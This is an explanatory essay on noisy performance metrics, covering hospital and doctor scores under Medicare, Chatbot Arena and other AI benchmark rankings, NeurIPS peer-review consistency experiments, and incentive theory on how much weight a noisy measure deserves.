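Doctors treat far fewer patients than hospitals do, so their scores are noisier. Timothy Hofer and colleagues (1999) showed this in a study of "report cards" for 232 doctors and about 3,600 patients with diabetes. Differences between doctors accounted for at most 4% of the variation in measures such as hospital admissions and blood sugar control. For a doctor with a typical number of patients, reliability was never above 0.40. A doctor could greatly improve a bad score for blood sugar control by dropping the one to three patients with the worst results.

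Goodwin, Lin and colleagues (2012), in *Variation in Length of Stay and Outcomes among Hospitalized Patients*, cite Hofer's finding that when doctors account for 4% of the variation, about 100 patients per doctor are enough for a reliability of 0.8. For 100 patients, the Spearman-Brown formula gives nearly the same reliability, (100 × 0.04) / (1 + 99 × 0.04) ≈ 0.81.

Goodwin and colleagues studied Texas doctors who specialise in treating hospital patients. The typical doctor had 98 Medicare admissions over two years. The table applies the same formula to the share of variation Goodwin and colleagues attributed to doctors.

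| Outcome | Variation due to the doctor | Reliability with 98 patients | Patients needed for 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of stay | 3.48% | 0.78 | 65 |
| Death within 30 days | 1.52% | 0.60 | 152 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.41% | 0.29 | 567 |
| Emergency visit within 30 days | 0.35% | 0.26 | 665 |

The last three reliabilities are probably too high, because the percentages appear to describe patients' underlying risk, and a yes-or-no outcome is a noisier record of that risk. Even with these estimates, a typical doctor would need more than 11 years of patients to reach a reliability of 0.7 for readmissions. Among 1,019 doctors, Goodwin and colleagues found none whose readmission rate differed significantly from the average.

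Length of stay was much more stable. Of the doctors whose patients had the shortest stays in 2008 and 2009, 51% had also been in the shortest fifth two years earlier, compared with 20% expected by chance. A manager who wanted a reliable number could rank doctors by length of stay, but that would reward doctors for sending patients home early, even when the patients weren't ready.

Insurers have also scored doctors by cost, so that they can charge patients less for seeing cheaper ones. John Adams, who wrote RAND's tutorial on reliability, and his colleagues tested these scores on Massachusetts claims in a 2010 paper, *Physician Cost Profiling*. They found that 59% of doctors had scores with a reliability below 0.7, and that a system with two price tiers would put 22% of doctors in the wrong one. Median reliability was 0.05 for vascular surgeons and 0.79 for gastroenterologists. A companion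 paper, *Incorporating statistical uncertainty in the use of physician cost profiles*, proposed a way to account for uncertainty when assigning doctors to cost categories, but did not ask insurers to give up the categories.

Congress created Medicare's Merit-based Incentive Payment System in 2015. It scores doctors on quality, cost and other measures, and raises or lowers their Medicare fees by up to 9%. Wilcock and colleagues expect its bonuses and penalties to depend substantially on luck, but they did not test this.

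In 2018 the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress on Medicare, recommended abolishing the scheme, partly because many doctors have too few patients for a reliable score. MedPAC also objected that doctors choose which quality measures to report, so two doctors with the same score may have been judged on different things. Congress did not repeal the scheme, and in September 2025 CMS was still inviting comments on its rules for the following year.

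### A rating that turned on one phone call

Medicare also rates Medicare Advantage plans from one to five stars, and plans with at least four stars qualify for bonus payments. One of the many measures behind the stars is whether a plan's call centre can help people who don't speak English. CMS checks this with test calls.

In 2024 UnitedHealthcare, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, sued over a single test call that CMS had marked as a failure. The company argued that the caller never asked the test's required question. In November a federal court in Texas agreed and ordered CMS to recalculate the company's rating without that call.

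The tester's error caused the failure, but the case also shows how a rating system can magnify a small accident. CMS converts each measure into whole stars, averages them, and rounds the result to the nearest half star, so one call can raise or lower the rating of a plan close to a cut-off. When nearly every plan passes nearly every call, the few failures are weak evidence of which plans are better.

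CMS recalculated the company's rating, and in November 2025 it proposed removing the call-centre measures and several other administrative measures from future ratings. It kept the star system. The lawsuit succeeded because CMS had broken its own testing rules, an argument that would not have been available to a plan that lost a star through ordinary bad luck.

### Whether the penalties improve care anyway

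The best defence of these penalties is that they only need to give every hospital a reason to improve. A hospital that prevents some readmissions lowers its expected penalty, however much luck affects the actual one. On this view, the penalties can be useful even if noise makes them unfair by penalising the wrong hospitals.

National figures gave this defence some early support. Rachael Zuckerman and colleagues reported in 2016 that readmissions for the conditions first targeted by the programme fell from 21.5% to 17.8% between 2007 and 2015. Readmissions for other conditions fell less, from 15.3% to 13.1%. Christopher Ody and colleagues replied in 2019 that much of the decline came from a change in billing standards, which let hospitals record more diagnoses per patient around the time the programme began. Their patients then looked sicker on paper, which lowered the risk-adjusted readmission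 rate. Correcting for this roughly halved the decline.

Another reply is that regression to the mean would lower an unusually high readmission rate even if the hospital did nothing. Wilcock and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sushant Joshi and others, which attributed a substantial part of the reductions under the programme to this effect. This is a strong objection to the claim that penalised hospitals improved because of their penalties, but a weaker one to the national figures, because good and bad luck should largely cancel out in an average over all hospitals.

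The penalty for hospital-acquired conditions has a similar history. Vsevolozhskaya and colleagues note that early evaluations reported fewer of these conditions, but later studies found no clear link between penalties and the quality of care. One of those later studies, by Roshun Sankaran and colleagues (2019), compared hospitals just over the threshold for a penalty with hospitals just under it. Chance largely determines which side these hospitals fall on, so the comparison resembles an experiment. The penalised hospitals did not improve significantly more than the others. This is good evidence that receiving a penalty changes little, but it cannot show whether the threat of one makes all hospitals more careful.

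Noise can also do harm. A bad hospital that escapes a penalty may see no need to change, while a good one that is penalised may spend money fixing a problem it doesn't have. Hospitals may also cut readmissions in ways that hurt patients. Wilcock and colleagues mention evidence that more heart failure patients have died since the programme started, although this does not prove that the programme caused the increase.

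The readmission penalty plausibly reduced readmissions somewhat, but the evidence that the size of a hospital's penalty reflects the hospital's quality is much weaker.

### Where the law keeps a metric in place

Beliefs about a metric, the usual starting point for explaining why it persists, may not matter much in Medicare. Even if every official at CMS accepted Wilcock's results in full, the agency would still have to penalise hospitals for excess readmissions, because the Social Security Act requires it and only Congress can repeal that requirement. The same is true of the rule that the worst quarter of hospitals for hospital-acquired conditions must lose 1% of their Medicare payments, and of the payment scheme for doctors.

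However, the law lets CMS decide how many years of data to use, which conditions to add and how to weight the parts of a score, and these choices reveal more about the agency. CMS is clearly aware of the noise, since its *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026) gives better reliability as a reason for adding Medicare Advantage patients to its quality measures. The law did not require CMS to shorten the period for readmission data to two years, so the agency itself chose to accept more noise to get more recent data.

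The payment scheme for doctors is the best-documented case of persistence so far. It affected doctors' pay, and MedPAC delivered its criticism directly to Congress, which could have ended the scheme but let it continue. Congress's inaction is weak evidence of why the scheme survived, though, because a law stays in force unless Congress acts to repeal it. Repeal takes a majority in both chambers, time on a crowded agenda and usually some agreement about a replacement. A metric can therefore stay in use after nearly everyone who works with it has lost confidence in it.

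## Records from machine learning: leaderboards and conference review

In machine learning, the people who run a leaderboard or a conference can usually change its rules without a legislature's approval. Noise is also easier to measure there than in finance or medicine, because researchers can enter the same model twice or send one paper to two committees.

### How much a benchmark score varies by chance

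Suppose a model solves 80% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. If the tasks are a random sample of those the model might face, the standard error of its score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error √2 times as large, or about 2.5 points, because their variances add. Two equally good models can therefore differ by about 5 points by chance.

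This overstates the problem when both models attempt the same tasks. Only the tasks that one model solves and the other fails help show which is better, and if the models are equally good, each of those is like a coin toss. With 50 such tasks, the gap between the two models' wins has a standard deviation of √50, or about 7 tasks. Chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 14 tasks (32 wins to 18), or 2.8 points on a 500-task benchmark.

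| Tasks that only one model solves | Standard error of the difference | Difference that chance rarely exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 160 (as with independent scores) | 2.5 points | 5.0 points |
| 80 | 1.8 points | 3.5 points |
| 50 | 1.4 points | 2.8 points |
| 20 | 0.9 points | 1.8 points |

The second row matches the rule of thumb that Wang derived from many pairs of real models.

Anyone with the task-by-task results can do this calculation, but few researchers report anything like it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmark papers from leading conferences. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, only 16% of them used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Readers of the other papers often couldn't tell whether the reported differences were noise. The review left out benchmarks that companies release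 without peer review.

Between 2018 and 2021, researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, similarly warned that an algorithm could look good or bad depending on the random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in a training run. In 2021 NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, added a checklist that asks authors whether they reported error bars, for example across seeds. Authors may answer no, as the conference's own organisers did for two other items in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023). The papers behind Bean and colleagues' 16% figure date from 2018 to 2024, both before and after the checklist was added, so the figure cannot show whether the checklist helped.

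### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has no fixed set of questions, because its voters ask whatever they like. The site turns their votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength and assumes that

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

where *a* and *b* are the two strengths. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes and converts them to points. Beating a strong opponent therefore raises a score more than beating a weak one.

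Singh and colleagues audited the site using data on 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Some developers tested versions privately before choosing one to publish. Meta tested the most, with 27 in the month before it released Llama 4. The audit found no academic laboratory that did this. Arena, the company that now runs the site, replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the system had room for.

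The two sides also disagree about how much private testing raises a score. The audit reports inconsistent figures from its simulation, with a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the auditors had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. In its own analysis, Arena found a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

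If several versions are equally good, luck alone will make the best score among them too high, on average by about 1.5 standard errors for ten versions, 2.0 for 27 and 2.2 for 50. The scores of Singh and colleagues' two identical copies each had a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way, so the standard error was about 10. By a rough calculation, luck would then add about 15 points to the best of ten versions and 20 to the best of 27. For ten versions to produce a gain of 100 points, their scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points, and most of that spread would have to come from real differences between the versions.

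Arena is therefore probably right that luck adds much less than 100 points. It also argues that helping developers find their best version is good, which is a fair defence if the versions really differ and the one voters prefer is also better for other purposes. But a small gain can still matter, since four models ranked between the identical copies, which were 17 points apart. Arena says this gap is within the expected noise, which is also a reason not to read much into the order of those four models.

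The audit's other main complaint was unequal access to data. By its estimate, OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 29.7% between them. To test how useful the data is, the auditors trained versions of a model on different mixtures. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% raised the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a fixed test designed to resemble the site, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that an AI judge scores ArenaHard, so the result may not carry over to human voters. If it does, developers with more data have an advantage that more votes would not remove.

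Unequal data may therefore cause systematic error, in addition to the noise and the gaming. Neither side is neutral, since several of the auditors worked for Cohere, which enters models on the leaderboard, and Arena sells evaluations to AI developers.

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to ban the withdrawal of scores and to limit how many versions a developer can test at once, perhaps to three. The policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) does neither, so developers may still test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw a version. But Arena now labels the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after its release, and it publishes a list of retired models. The new votes reduce the effect of luck on the original score, so the change addresses some of the noise. It doesn't address developers' unequal access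 to data, because Arena still shares conversations with the developers whose unreleased models it tests.

The leaderboard kept growing after the audit. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every major laboratory used the leaderboard and that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026.

### How few votes can change first place

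A separate group of audits measures how many votes must be removed to change the leader. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each vote affected the gap between closely ranked models, then removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking. In a set of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, removing two put a different version of GPT-4 first. In both votes, the new leader had lost to a model ranked below 40th.

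The result sounds worse than it is because the method looks for the most damaging votes, whereas chance affects votes at random. It also depends on how close the top two are. Removing 17 of 109,892 basketball games from a similar ranking of NBA teams changed the leader. In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) found that up to 30 random changes barely affected the overall order of models on Chatbot Arena. They also tried a stricter test, in which a lower-ranked model had to overtake the one above it by more than the margins of error. This took 13 times as many changes on average across their datasets.

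The sensible conclusion is that the two versions of GPT-4 were tied. Arena can report such ties because it also publishes rankings based on confidence intervals. The audits are indirect evidence of noise at the top of the list and stronger evidence that the site can be gamed. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which adding a few hundred fake votes to 1.7 million real ones significantly changed the top of the ranking.

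Better questions and judges may make rankings less sensitive to a few votes. On MT-bench, where experts compared answers to 80 carefully written questions, Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes (2.7%) to change the leader, compared with 0.003% of votes on Chatbot Arena. However, MT-bench compared only six models, so its top two may simply have been further apart.

### Errors that more testing does not remove

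Some benchmarks have wrong answers in the answer key. BIRD tests whether a model can turn an ordinary question into SQL, the language used to query databases. In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) had four language models each write a query for every one of BIRD's 1,534 public tasks. A program then learned which models were reliable on which kinds of query and flagged official answers that looked wrong.

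The program flagged 37.2% of the tasks. To correct for its mistakes, the researchers checked 200 tasks by hand and found that it caught 86% of the faulty answers and wrongly flagged 9% of the sound ones. The true error rate *e* therefore satisfies

0.372 = 0.86*e* + 0.09(1 − *e*)

which gives an *e* of about 37%, with a margin of error from 30% to 43%.

This is systematic error, because a correct query will fail every time if the official answer is wrong. The leading systems on BIRD are only 1 to 3 points apart, and Zhou and colleagues calculate that errors in the official answers make it impossible to separate first place from the next 20. Their calculation assumes that fixing the answers would move each system's score independently and by as much as possible. The scores of similar systems would probably move together, so fewer systems may be tied. BIRD's maintainers had already tried to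 fix the errors with an expert review in November 2025, but 47 of the 68 that the researchers found by hand remained.

Formatting can also change a score. Testers often show a model a few solved examples before the real question. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character separating these examples, trying 30 punctuation marks and symbols. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, varied by 18 to 29 percentage points for three small models, and the researchers could put any of the models first by choosing the right character. GPT-4o's scores ranged from 33% with a question mark to 79% with an "@" sign, and a larger version of Llama varied at least as much as a small one. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

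A given character used to separate the examples shifts the scores in much the same way on every run, so within one test the effect is a systematic error. It looks like noise when someone compares results from laboratories that chose their formats arbitrarily, and it becomes gaming if a developer picks the format that favours its own model. Telling the model which character was used reduced the problem and raised one model's MMLU score by 14 points.

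*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined how the ranking of over 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard would change if distortions in the scores were removed. The leaderboard averaged scores on six benchmarks. The paper's statistical model separated a general ability, which raises scores on all six, from skills specific to one benchmark. It also adjusted for each model's size, its type of tuning and who had submitted it. When the models were ranked by general ability alone, only one from the original top 1% stayed there, although about 90% of those in the original top tenth remained in the top tenth.

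Much of what the paper removed as "noise" was not chance. The identity of the submitter explained about 9% of the variation in scores, which Hardy and colleagues attribute to real differences in data, computing power and training methods. A laboratory would want to reward a team for some of those. The turnover at the top was also greater than random noise alone would produce. With a correlation of 0.86 between the old and new rankings, about half of the top 1% would have stayed in the top 1% if the rankings differed only by random noise and scores followed a bell curve. Something else must have lifted the leaders in particular, perhaps tuning aimed at these six benchmarks.

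### Whether rankings can be stable when scores are not

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt partly defends benchmarks. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". He thinks they are badly flawed, but has studied why they drove progress anyway. One reason he gives is that a benchmark can rank models correctly even if its scores are unreliable.

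The best evidence comes from ImageNet, the field's dominant benchmark in the 2010s for recognising objects in photographs. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set by following the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, so the old scores were a poor guide to performance on new photographs. But models that did better on the old test generally did better on the new one too. If a harder test lowers every model's score by a similar amount, their order stays the same. For a similar reason, comparisons between models are more precise when the models are tested on the same tasks.

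The defence works best when the models compared differ widely in performance. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, for example, the broad order held up after Hardy and colleagues' adjustments, but the top 1% did not. A stable order from good to bad is enough to show that a field is progressing, but it doesn't justify rewarding a team for coming first instead of fifth.

Hardt himself thinks the argument is weaker for language models, and Su and colleagues summarise two of his reasons. First, developers train these models on so much text that it may include the test questions, and a model that has memorised the answers gains an advantage its rivals don't share. Second, modern benchmarks combine many different tasks, and the combined ranking can depend on which other models take part.

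Some leaderboards rank models by mean win rate, the share of rivals that a model beats on each task, averaged over the tasks. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and loses to it on a third. A leads with a mean win rate of 2/3, against 1/3 for B. Then two weak models join, which lose to both A and B on the first two tasks but finish behind B and ahead of A on the third. A's mean win rate is still 2/3, but B's rises to 7/9, so B now leads even though neither model has changed.

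| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 67% |
| Model B | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 78% |

B now leads, even though neither its scores nor A's have changed. Repeating the tests would give the same order, so the change is not noise, but it makes first place a poor basis for a bonus. Guanhua Zhang and Hardt argued in 2024 that when a benchmark with many tasks covers more diverse skills, its rankings become more sensitive to irrelevant changes like this one.

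Replacing the mean win rate with a simple average would solve this problem but make gaming easier. In *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026) calculated how many of the 24 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard a developer would have to include in a model's training for it to reach first place. For a typical model, the number was 13 under a simple average and 22 under the mean win rate.

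### Two committees for the same paper

Researchers' careers depend on conference papers at least as much as on leaderboards, because universities and companies often count publications at leading conferences when they hire. NeurIPS has twice tested its decisions by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014 as programme chairs and revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer and colleagues, the 2021 chairs, repeated the experiment with five times as many papers.

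| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that went to two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers accepted by only one committee | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Same figure if decisions were random | 37.5% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |

If two committees had each accepted papers at random at the 2021 acceptance rate of 22.7%, they would have disagreed on 35% of papers (2 × 0.227 × 0.773). The actual committees disagreed less often, but about half of the accepted papers would have been different with another committee. The 2021 disagreement rate counts 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Excluding those papers raises the rate to 27%.

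The correlation in the last row estimates the reliability of a single committee's score, because two committees judged the same papers. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging two committees' scores would raise reliability to about 0.74. Reaching the 0.9 that psychologists recommend for decisions about individuals would take between six and seven committees per paper.

The effect on a career can be large. If two equally good researchers each submit four papers, and each paper has a 50% chance of acceptance, there is a 29% chance that one will have at least two more papers accepted than the other.

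Some of the disagreement came from papers that could have gone either way. In 2021 the organisers showed committee members the other committee's reviews of papers the two committees had disagreed on. In 48% of the replies, the member said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45%, the member stood by their own committee's decision, and in only 7% did the member think the other committee had been right. The replies covered 99 of the 203 disputed papers.

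Cortes and Lawrence blame reviewers' subjectivity. They estimate that about half the variation in reviewers' scores, after adjusting for how harshly each person marks, is opinion that other reviewers don't share. The true share may be higher. If half the variation were subjective and reviewers' opinions were independent, averaging three reviewers' scores should have produced a correlation of about 0.75 between the committees, well above the 0.55 they observed.

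They also checked how often other researchers had cited the papers seven years later. Reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations among the 414 accepted papers, but higher scores went with more citations among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere. They conclude that the committees were good at spotting weak papers and poor at spotting strong ones. Citations are a crude measure of quality, and accepted papers have a narrow range of scores, which makes a correlation harder to find. Still, the 2021 results also suggest that committees have trouble identifying the strongest papers. One committee chose 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were chosen by both.

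### What the organisers did with the results

The organisers, Cortes and Lawrence, openly acknowledge their findings. They recommend clearer scoring criteria and advise the field to give less weight to top-conference publications when judging individual researchers. But they warn against pursuing consistency for its own sake, because two committees that accepted the papers with the most references would agree perfectly and still choose badly. If errors are unavoidable, some variation may be useful because it stops reviewers from rejecting the same kind of paper every time.

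Beygelzimer and colleagues found no sign that decisions had become noisier, although submissions had grown from 1,678 to 9,122. They told authors not to be too discouraged by rejection and warned that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions. They also invited debate about more radical options, such as abandoning acceptance decisions or reviewing papers only for technical correctness.

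The 2021 conference kept the usual system. It accepted 25.6% of submissions, including 92 papers that got in only because the experiment gave them a second chance. That experiment appears to be the latest full repeat at NeurIPS.

NeurIPS meets the conditions for persistence more clearly than the finance cases do. The organisers collected the evidence themselves, yet in 2021 the conference was still selecting papers in much the same way as in 2014. They had a reason to continue, because the committees' decisions, though noisy, were better than chance. It is less clear whether the employers who count accepted papers know about the experiments.

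## When keeping a noisy metric is the right choice

Economists who study pay have shown that an employer should usually give a noisy measure of performance some weight, and they have worked out how much. This is a stronger defense of a noisy metric than the one the NeurIPS committees give, which is that it beats chance.

### Why a noisy measure deserves some weight

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, studied an employer who sees the results of someone's work but not the effort behind them, so pay has to depend on results, which are partly luck. He proved that the employer and the worker can both gain from a contract that also uses a second measure, "regardless of how noisy it is", as long as that measure carries some information about effort that the results lack. Economists call this the informativeness principle. A measure with no such information, such as a coin toss,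 should have no effect on pay.

One of his examples is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs before it breaks down. Some breakdowns start in a part the repairman doesn't look after. If the employer can find out which part failed, it can pay more when the failure was outside the repairman's control, which lets it get the same effort at a lower cost.

Noise never completely cancels a measure's value, because the employer can always give the measure less weight. Halving the weight roughly halves the benefit from extra effort but cuts the cost of the added risk to a quarter, so at a small enough weight the benefit exceeds the cost.

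The proof assumes that the measure costs nothing to collect and use, and it does not show how valuable the measure is. A very noisy measure may be worth less than it costs to collect and use. Holmström also notes that the result can fail if the employer considers only simple contracts, such as pay that rises in fixed steps.

Even so, the principle supports the argument that Medicare's penalties can motivate hospitals despite the noise. In Holmström's model, the employer can predict how hard people will work under a given contract. If all the workers are alike, they make the same effort, so every difference between their scores is luck and the metric's reliability is zero, yet the bonus still motivates them. A year-to-year correlation near zero, like the one Kahneman found, therefore does not prove that a bonus is useless. A critic also has to show that effort does little to raise the score,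 which is plausible for picking shares but much less so for preventing hospital infections.

### How much weight it deserves

Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), gives a formula for the best weight when pay is a fixed salary plus a share of the score:

b = 1 / (1 + r c σ²)

- *b* is the weight, or the amount of pay that each extra point of the score brings.
- *r* measures how much the worker dislikes risk. It is zero for someone who cares only about average pay.
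- *c* measures how quickly extra effort becomes unpleasant or costly for the worker.
- *σ²* is the noise variance of the score.

The formula follows from three steps, if the score equals effort plus noise and each unit of effort is worth 1 to the employer:

1. An effort of *e* costs the worker ½*ce*². One more unit of effort earns *b* and costs *ce*, so the worker stops at *e* = *b*/*c*.
2. The noise gives the worker's pay a variance of *b*²*σ*². To make up for this risk, the employer has to pay an extra ½*rb*²*σ*² on average.
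3. The total gain to both sides is the value of the effort minus these two costs, or *b*/*c* − *b*²/(2*c*) − ½*rb*²*σ*². It is largest at the value of *b* in the formula.

If *r* and *c* are both 1, a noise variance of 1 gives a weight of 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.5. A noise variance of 9 gives 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1.

Suppose a firm set the weight at 0.5 because it believed the noise variance was 1, and an audit then finds that the variance is 9. The table shows the value of each possible response.

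| Weight | Value of effort | Cost of effort | Cost of risk | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (metric dropped) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 (best weight) | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 0.5 (old weight) | 0.5 | 0.125 | 1.125 | −0.75 |

The firm should keep the metric but reduce its weight. Leaving the weight at 0.5 is much worse than dropping the metric, because in this model any weight more than twice the best one is worse than having no bonus. The theory therefore supports reducing the weight when a metric proves noisier than expected, but it doesn't justify leaving a large bonus unchanged.

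Real employers do not clearly follow the formula. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (Prendergast, 2002) reviewed 11 studies of executives. Three found weaker incentives where results were more uncertain, three found stronger ones, and five found no relationship. In sharecropping and franchising, incentives were stronger where risk was higher.

Prendergast argues that employers give people more freedom when they don't know what those people should be doing. In the paper's example, a construction company knows how to do business in Canada but not in Armenia. It supervises its Canadian project manager closely and pays a salary with a small bonus. It lets its Armenian manager make most of the decisions and ties that manager's pay to the project's profit, because it has no better way to keep a check on the work. Tying pay closely to a noisy metric can therefore be sensible, but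 Prendergast expects this only where output is easy to measure and hard to distort. Fund managers fit that description fairly well, since they choose their own investments and cannot easily fake their returns.

Employers have other reasons to set the weight below the formula's. People usually have several tasks, and a bonus for one draws effort away from the others. Holmström gives the example of a salesperson who can raise either the number of sales, which is easy to count, or the firm's reputation, which is not. The firm can then get more attention to reputation by paying less for sales. In the lecture, Holmström also defends some pay for luck. Removing the whole effect of oil prices from oil executives' pay would distort their investment decisions, because they would no longer have a reason to plan for price changes.

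### Motivating effort and selecting people

The argument for giving a noisy metric a small weight is about motivating effort, and it is much weaker when an organisation uses the score to choose people. In *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures*, Kane and Staiger (2002) make this distinction for school test scores, which states used both to reward schools and to identify schools for others to copy. A state can deal with noise in the rewards by making them smaller, but it needs a less noisy measure to identify the best schools.

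Most of the luck in a noisy metric can also cancel out over many years of bonuses, but not when one year's score decides a dismissal. Suppose someone receives a small bonus every year for 30 years, based on a score with a yearly reliability of 0.1. If the person's skill stays the same, the Spearman-Brown formula puts the reliability of the total at (30 × 0.1) / (1 + 29 × 0.1), or about 0.77. A firm that dismisses the same person after one bad year relies on a single score with a reliability of 0.1, and no later scores can correct a mistake.

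*Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmström, 1999) cites proofs by Roy Radner and Ariel Rubinstein that long contracts can eliminate the loss from noisy incentives if people value future pay as much as present pay. Most people don't, so long contracts reduce the loss but don't eliminate it. The paper also shows that noise does more damage when the reward is a reputation. When results are noisy, employers learn less from each one, so working hard now raises future wages less. This weakens the case for using metrics like conference acceptances to motivate effort, because their main reward is a better chance at the next job.

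Teachers' value-added scores estimate how much their pupils improved compared with similar pupils elsewhere. According to *What Are Error Rates for Classifying Teacher and School Performance*, comparing one teacher with the average is likely to give the wrong answer about 35% of the time with one year of data and 25% with three years. A school district might reasonably use these scores to decide which teachers to observe more closely, but they are poor grounds for dismissal.

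Institutions often have to make selections even when their metric is noisy, and using more of the data they already have helps. Kane and Staiger found that a carefully weighted average of past test scores explained more than twice as much of the variation in schools' later performance as a single year's scores did. In most cases, a simple average achieved more than half of that improvement.

### What would replace the metric

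A noisy metric may also be worth keeping because the alternative is worse. Brookings' *Evaluating Teachers* makes two arguments for keeping value-added scores. The first is that they are about as reliable as the measures behind important decisions in other fields, such as college entrance tests, surgeons' death rates and baseball players' batting averages (Education Week, 2010). This is a weak defence, because those measures may also carry too much weight. The better argument is that ignoring value-added scores typically makes decisions about teachers less reliable, since schools then have to depend on whatever information is left.

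An institution that drops a noisy metric is usually left with a manager's opinion. The standard test of such opinions is to correlate two supervisors' ratings of the same employees. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) combined 132 samples and found an average correlation of 0.65, with 0.57 for ratings of managers and 0.68 for ratings of other employees. Earlier estimates were around 0.52, according to *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*. *Selection tests work better than we think they do* cites a 2000 study by Scullen and colleagues in which only 21% to 25% of the variance in ratings reflected the person being rated.

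Even the lower estimates for supervisors' ratings are well above the yearly reliability of the results of Kahneman's advisers, which was probably no more than about 0.08. If noise were the only concern, their firm might have done better by having managers rate the advisers. But two supervisors can agree because they share a prejudice or like the same people, which raises measured reliability without making the ratings more accurate. The best argument for the metric is that it is harder for a manager to skew in favour of friends.

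Managers' ratings can also fail to separate people, and a noisy score contains more information than a rating that nearly everyone shares. *Value-Added* (Glazerman, Goldhaber and colleagues, 2010) cites a study of 12 US school districts. In districts with only two possible ratings, more than 99% of teachers were rated satisfactory. In districts with more than two ratings, 94% received one of the top two.

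Sometimes the noisier of two metrics is also the fairer one. In North Carolina, the correlation from one year to the next was 0.77 for schools' average maths scores and 0.41 for the average gains their pupils made during the year. Kane and Staiger point out that much of the stability in average scores may come from the families each school serves. Replacing gains with average scores would reduce noise by rewarding schools for having richer pupils. Gains only partly solve this problem, because pupils with more educated parents also improved more.

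Another reason to keep a metric is to compare results over time. The NeurIPS organisers could tell that decisions had not become noisier since 2014 only because the review process had stayed much the same. Replacing a metric can also introduce new errors. In 1999 New York City mistakenly sent 9,000 pupils to summer school because a test publisher had wrongly matched one year's scale to another's. Comparability matters most to people tracking a whole field, which is the use Hardt defends for benchmark rankings, and less to those who set individual bonuses.

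### When a change is worth its cost

New metrics cost money to design, explain and test, and people need time to learn how they work. A change pays when

yearly gain × years of use > cost of switching

Suppose a better bonus formula would be worth $40,000 a year to a firm, but switching would cost $150,000 for software, legal advice and a year of running both formulas side by side. The firm would recover that cost after three years and nine months, so it should switch only if it expects to use the new formula for longer than that. Over three years, for example, the new formula would be worth $120,000, which is $30,000 less than the cost of switching.

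The cost of changing the formula should include everything the firm would spend or lose from now on because of the change, such as the break in its records, but not what it has already spent on the old formula, because it can't recover that money either way.

The cost of replacing a noisy metric is a better reason to keep using it than to keep tying large bonuses to it. Reducing a bonus from half of someone's salary to a tenth requires no new data and little new software, although the firm may have to renegotiate contracts. When the change costs that little, even a modest yearly gain justifies it.

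### Signs of justified and mistaken keeping

Outsiders rarely know what an institution's leaders believe about a metric, but they can see what the leaders do after an audit. Four responses suggest that the institution has kept the metric for good reasons.

**The institution lowers the metric's weight.** This is the most direct sign, because the formula gives the metric a lower weight whenever an audit finds more noise than expected. An institution may have reasons to keep the weight unchanged, such as Prendergast's point about freedom to make decisions, but it should be able to state them.

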